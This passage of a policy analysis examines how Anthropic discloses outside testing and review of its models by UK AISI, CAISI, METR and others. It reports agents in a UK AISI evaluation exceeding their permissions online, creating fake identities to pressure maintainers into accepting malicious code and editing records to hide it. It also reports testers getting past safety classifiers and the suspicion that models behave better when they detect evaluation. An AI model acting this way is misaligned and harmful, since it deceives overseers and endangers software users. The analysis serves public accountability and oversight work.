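That is close to Commitment VIII on model risks, and a company that fails to publish the required documents can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic would now find it hard to stop disclosing information about its testers, regardless of its Seoul promise. But a summary of the "extent" of outside involvement could be very short, and the act doesn't explicitly require answers to the strict reading's questions about access, publication and effect.

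The law also doesn't require a developer to say who outside the company judges whether its framework is adequate or checks that it follows the framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, which is a kind of outside check on adherence. For Anthropic, though, that framework is the compliance document, not the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary and keeps separate. If Anthropic never commissioned the yearly procedural review, it would therefore be breaking a promise but probably not the law.

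## What the record of actual tests and reviews shows

Anthropic has explained individual tests better than a reader of its standing documents would expect. In several cases between 2024 and the summer of 2026, readers could find out which outsiders took part, what access they had and sometimes what Anthropic changed as a result. But in September 2026 Anthropic released a model that UK AISI had not tested, and the public learned of this from a newspaper. METR's reviews show most clearly the terms on which outsiders work, largely because METR describes those terms itself.

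### Government testing up to the summer of 2026

In August 2024, three months after Seoul, the American institute now called CAISI signed an agreement with Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn, the American and British institutes carried out their first joint test, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October. Anthropic mentioned the test in its launch announcement but gave no results. The institutes published the results in November. In most of the American institute's tests, publicly known tricks defeated the model's built-in safeguards, as they had with other companies' models.

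Anthropic gave a much fuller account in September 2025, in a post called *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both institutes had tested early versions of its classifiers, the filters that block help with weapons, before Anthropic deployed them. They could try the system with its protections on or off, read documentation on how the safeguards worked and see how the filters scored their requests. The testers found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that many kinds of request got past the filters. Anthropic said it then restructured the safeguards instead of just fixing the specific flaw.

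That post explains when the institutes became involved, what they were given and what their findings changed, which answers most of the strict reading's questions about model risks. It gives little detail about what the institutes are allowed to publish. Adding two sentences from the post would have greatly improved the Hub's passage on outside evaluators.

The next good evidence is in Anthropic's 2026 system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is more than 300 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, went only to selected partners. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It says that outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training (which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests), without it, or both, and that their input contributes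 to its risk ratings and launch decisions. Anthropic refers readers to section 5 of its Frontier Compliance Framework for how it asks for that input.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has nearly the same explanation. The two cards also describe individual outsiders' work, in varying detail:

| Card | Tester | Subject | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
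| June | UK AISI | Cyberattack skills, strength of safeguards, alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning | A separate section on each |
| June | Deloitte | Biological weapons | Testers generally used an earlier version without refusals, plus web search and research tools; the panel found it more capable than its predecessor |
| June and September | METR | Automated AI research | Findings "consistent" with Anthropic's own conclusion |
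| September | Trajectory Labs | Cyber safeguards | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; no universal way past the safeguards |
| September | 10a Labs | Cyber safeguards | 6,700 prompts; no successful attack |

The entry for Trajectory Labs, a commercial testing firm, is a good model for the others because it shows that the testers spent 74 hours, which helps readers judge how much their failure to break in means. That is a real effort, but a determined criminal group could spend far longer.

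CAISI is harder to find in the two cards, neither of which has a section headed with its name. Some of its work may be secret, but Anthropic could still say whether CAISI tested a given model.

### What UK AISI found after release

UK AISI also tests models that are already in use, and it has published findings that embarrass their developers. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation began on 25 July and consisted of 122 runs, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*). Agents broke the rules in ten runs. UK AISI counted 19 separate incidents, of which 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved an OpenAI model.

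In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's human maintainers to approve the code. When they questioned it, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A reviewer eventually caught and rejected the code.

UK AISI disclosed that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers, so the agents were less restricted than the models ordinary users get. Anthropic responded that it was gathering details with the institute and doing its own analysis of Claude's reasoning.

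In October, UK AISI and Anthropic still disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported. One explanation was better training. The other was that the newer models could tell they were being evaluated, which would make the improvement much less reassuring. Their public disagreement is evidence about the terms of UK AISI's work, because it shows that the institute can publish a serious finding about Claude and dispute Anthropic's interpretation of it.

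The finding probably also affected Anthropic's risk assessment. Ten days after UK AISI's disclosure, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering February to July 2026. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". In the September card, Anthropic attributed that change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" from cybersecurity evaluations. It didn't single out UK AISI, so readers can't tell how much the institute's work contributed to the change.

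### The model UK AISI did not get

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It wrote in its launch post that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, relayed the story and described British fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

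*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. The British government replied only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

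Anthropic appears to have given no public reason for leaving UK AISI out. A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

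This explanation doesn't entirely fit. The official said it had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", but Jones noted that UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Perhaps the two companies received different requests, or read the same one differently. Anthropic also had particular reason for caution, because the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to its previous models in June. The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2026) that those restrictions had already unsettled other countries' safety institutes (*US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

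Anthropic publicly disclosed that access was restricted to American organisations, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) mentioned the restriction the day after the launch. But readers could not safely infer from this that UK AISI had no access, because Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected partners and UK AISI had still tested it.

The June card has four sections on UK AISI's work, while the September card's table of contents lists none. A reader who compared the two could have suspected a change, but an omission from the contents is a poor way to disclose one. Anthropic appears to have made no statement before the Financial Times story that UK AISI had not tested the model.

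Anthropic's best defence is that the decision may not have been its own, and that it may not have been free to discuss a request from the White House. That could excuse withholding the model. It is a weaker excuse for saying nothing about the test, since Anthropic could have written "UK AISI did not test this model before release" without revealing a secret or criticising anyone. The signatories promised at Seoul to explain changes in their approach publicly, with reasons. The Hub's statement that Anthropic and the institute "have worked" together remained literally true throughout.

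The hold on British testing ended within weeks. The Trump administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that he wouldn't promise the arrangement was permanent.

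A published test proves that outsiders took part, and often reveals the terms, but a company that quietly skips a test leaves no such record. The skipped test described here became public because people talked to a reporter, and nobody outside the companies and governments involved can know whether there were others.

### METR's reviews and their terms

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments reveal more about the outsiders' role than METR's tests of the models do, because the reviews usually list what Anthropic gave METR.

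| Review | Subject | Non-public material METR had |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material |
| March 2026 | Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 | The report with five passages missing from the public text, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report | Included what METR had received for the March review |
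| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and evidence about how the companies control them |

The first review was part of a pilot that *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes as practice for possible future duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bowman and colleagues released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that its reviewers had both the full draft and the version prepared for the public. A reviewer needs both to judge whether the cuts hide anything important.

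Anthropic itself later explained this part of the arrangement in an April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It said that some external reviewers would get the redacted text and that it would ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. It did not name the reviewers there.

METR's comments and Anthropic's text also developed together in the reviews of March and May 2026. METR (2026) first reviewed the February version of the Opus 4.6 report, then a revised version that it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to publish similar changes. METR (2026) followed a similar procedure in May, and each time it published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require Anthropic to respond to a reviewer, so this is some of the best evidence that reviews have an effect. It shows an effect on a report's wording and argument,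 but not that a review has ever delayed a model.

The May review is also a useful check on Anthropic's summaries. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In the June system card, Anthropic described METR's testing of the new model as consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about automated research. Both statements can be true, since they concern different exercises and a correct conclusion can rest on a weak argument. But someone who read only the card would get a more favorable impression of METR's opinion than someone who read both documents.

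The four-company exercise gave METR more freedom. METR explained that Anthropic and the others approved which non-public evidence it could disclose, but had no editorial control over its public report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR added that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. This is close to a full answer on what outsiders may publish, because companies can withhold evidence but can't change the conclusions, and readers learn whether the withheld evidence mattered.

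On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report. Its best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Careful readers of the public version would therefore have overestimated one of Anthropic's main safeguards, and they could learn this only because an outsider had seen the withheld examples.

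This also makes the policy's narrow conditions for mandatory review harder to defend. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review as of the August report. METR's work so far has depended mostly on Anthropic's willingness to invite it.

In mid-October Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight. A reviewer who works closely with a company's staff and needs their cooperation to return has reasons to be lenient. The company can also choose a reviewer it expects to be friendly.

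Anthropic can point to its policy's rules on conflicts of interest. It can also point to the shortage of established organisations that can do this work, which fairly explains why it relies so heavily on one. METR's published criticisms are a stronger defence than either, because a reviewer that had lost its independence would have been unlikely to write that Anthropic's argument was inadequate or that its monitoring was weaker than it looked.

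Closer access could make METR's independence harder to protect, but researchers who can look through a company's internal systems themselves have a better chance of finding what it left out of the documents it selected for review. Rules about conflicts of interest can't solve this problem, because even honest reviewers may miss such omissions if they see only those documents.
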